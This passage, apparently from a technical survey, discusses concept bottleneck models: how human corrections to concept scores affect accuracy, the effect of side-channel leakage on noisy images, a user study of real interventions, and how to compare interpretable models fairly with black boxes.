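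Making a model easier to correct can lower its accuracy when no one corrects it. Koh and colleagues' independent bottleneck did best on X-rays when they corrected every concept, but slightly worse than the others when they corrected none. On birds, a joint model that passed on probabilities instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, but its accuracy without them was 77.6%, compared with 80.1% for the usual joint model.

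### When a correction misfires

Correcting a concept score helps only if the label predictor uses the score as the concept's name suggests. The leaky crow model predicted "American crow" when the "black wing" score was above 0.81 and "fish crow" when it was lower. If a person correctly sets "black wing" to 1 for a fish crow, the model changes its right answer to "American crow". In X-ray models trained with very little weight on the concept loss, Koh and colleagues found that replacing all the scores with true values slightly increased the error. The concepts in the models that Tapli and colleagues built on random strings have no true values for a person to supply.

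A side channel causes a further problem on unfamiliar images. Correcting a concept in a Concept Embedding Model only selects its "present" or "absent" vector, which the network still computes from the image. If the image is noisy, that vector may be unlike any the model saw in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this "leakage poisoning". They found that, even with every concept corrected, the model was much less accurate on noisy bird images than on clean ones. With the same corrections, a plain bottleneck was equally accurate on both, because its corrected scores are constants that don't depend on the image.

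However, the plain bottleneck loses a lot of accuracy when concepts are missing. With a quarter of CUB's concepts, it scored 56.5% without corrections, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary network and 74.4% for the Concept Embedding Model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' model, MixCEM, is meant to combine the advantages of the bottleneck and the Concept Embedding Model. It gives each concept a fixed vector plus an image-dependent part scaled by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's predicted probability and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. MixCEM keeps 53% of the image-dependent part at p = 0.9 and none at p = 0.5.

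MixCEM scored 74.5% on the same clean bird images, and its accuracy after corrections on noisy images was far higher than the Concept Embedding Model's. So a side channel need not interfere with corrections as much as earlier designs suggested. Debot and Marra likewise report that penalising reliance on the side channel makes corrections more effective. Without corrections, though, noise in 5% of pixels reduced MixCEM's accuracy to 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the Concept Embedding Model.

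### Whether people make the corrections

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami and colleagues note that tests of intervention usually assume an ideal setting in which every concept receives its true value. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested real users instead. Its 705 participants classified either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or photographs of sparrows as one of two species. The model had six concepts and was right on 80% of the examples shown.

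| Help given | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

The difference between the last row and the label alone was not statistically significant on either task. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows in the last row to 86%, which is significantly better than the label alone, but the people who remain may have been more motivated. The same exclusion made no difference for emails, whose concepts, such as "time pressure", are more subjective.

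Participants also missed most of the model's mistakes. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. Simulations that correct every value therefore show what a perfect user could achieve, and real users may achieve far less.

### Counting gains against the accuracy cost

A fair comparison changes the model and keeps everything else the same. For changed data, this means testing the self-explaining model and its matched baseline on the same changed images, and reporting their difference in accuracy next to the difference on unchanged images. Averaging the two differences makes sense only if someone can estimate how often the change will occur in use.

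For corrections, both models need the help of the same person. A user of a black box cannot correct its concepts but can overrule its label. Suppose the accuracies are as follows:

| Model | Alone | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 85% | 88% |
| Self-explaining model | 83% | 90% |

The accuracy cost is 2 points without a person and −2 points with one, which is a gain of 2 points. The difference between the interpretable model with a person (90) and the black box alone (85) overstates this gain by 3 points, because the person would have improved the black box by that much too.

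Bogani and colleagues' study makes part of this comparison. Participants who saw only a label received it from the same concept model, so the study measures what the concepts add to that label, not whether people would do better with a more accurate black box.

Comparisons should also count the information supplied by the person making the correction. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trained models to tell odd digits from even ones on data where colour revealed the answer, then reversed the colours in the test. Every model failed without correction. After a correction to the concept "number", the paper's own model reached about 90%, the largest improvement of any model tested. This is good evidence that its label predictor had not learned the colour shortcut, but it is not an accuracy gain over a black box, because anyone who can supply the number already knows whether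 it is odd or even.
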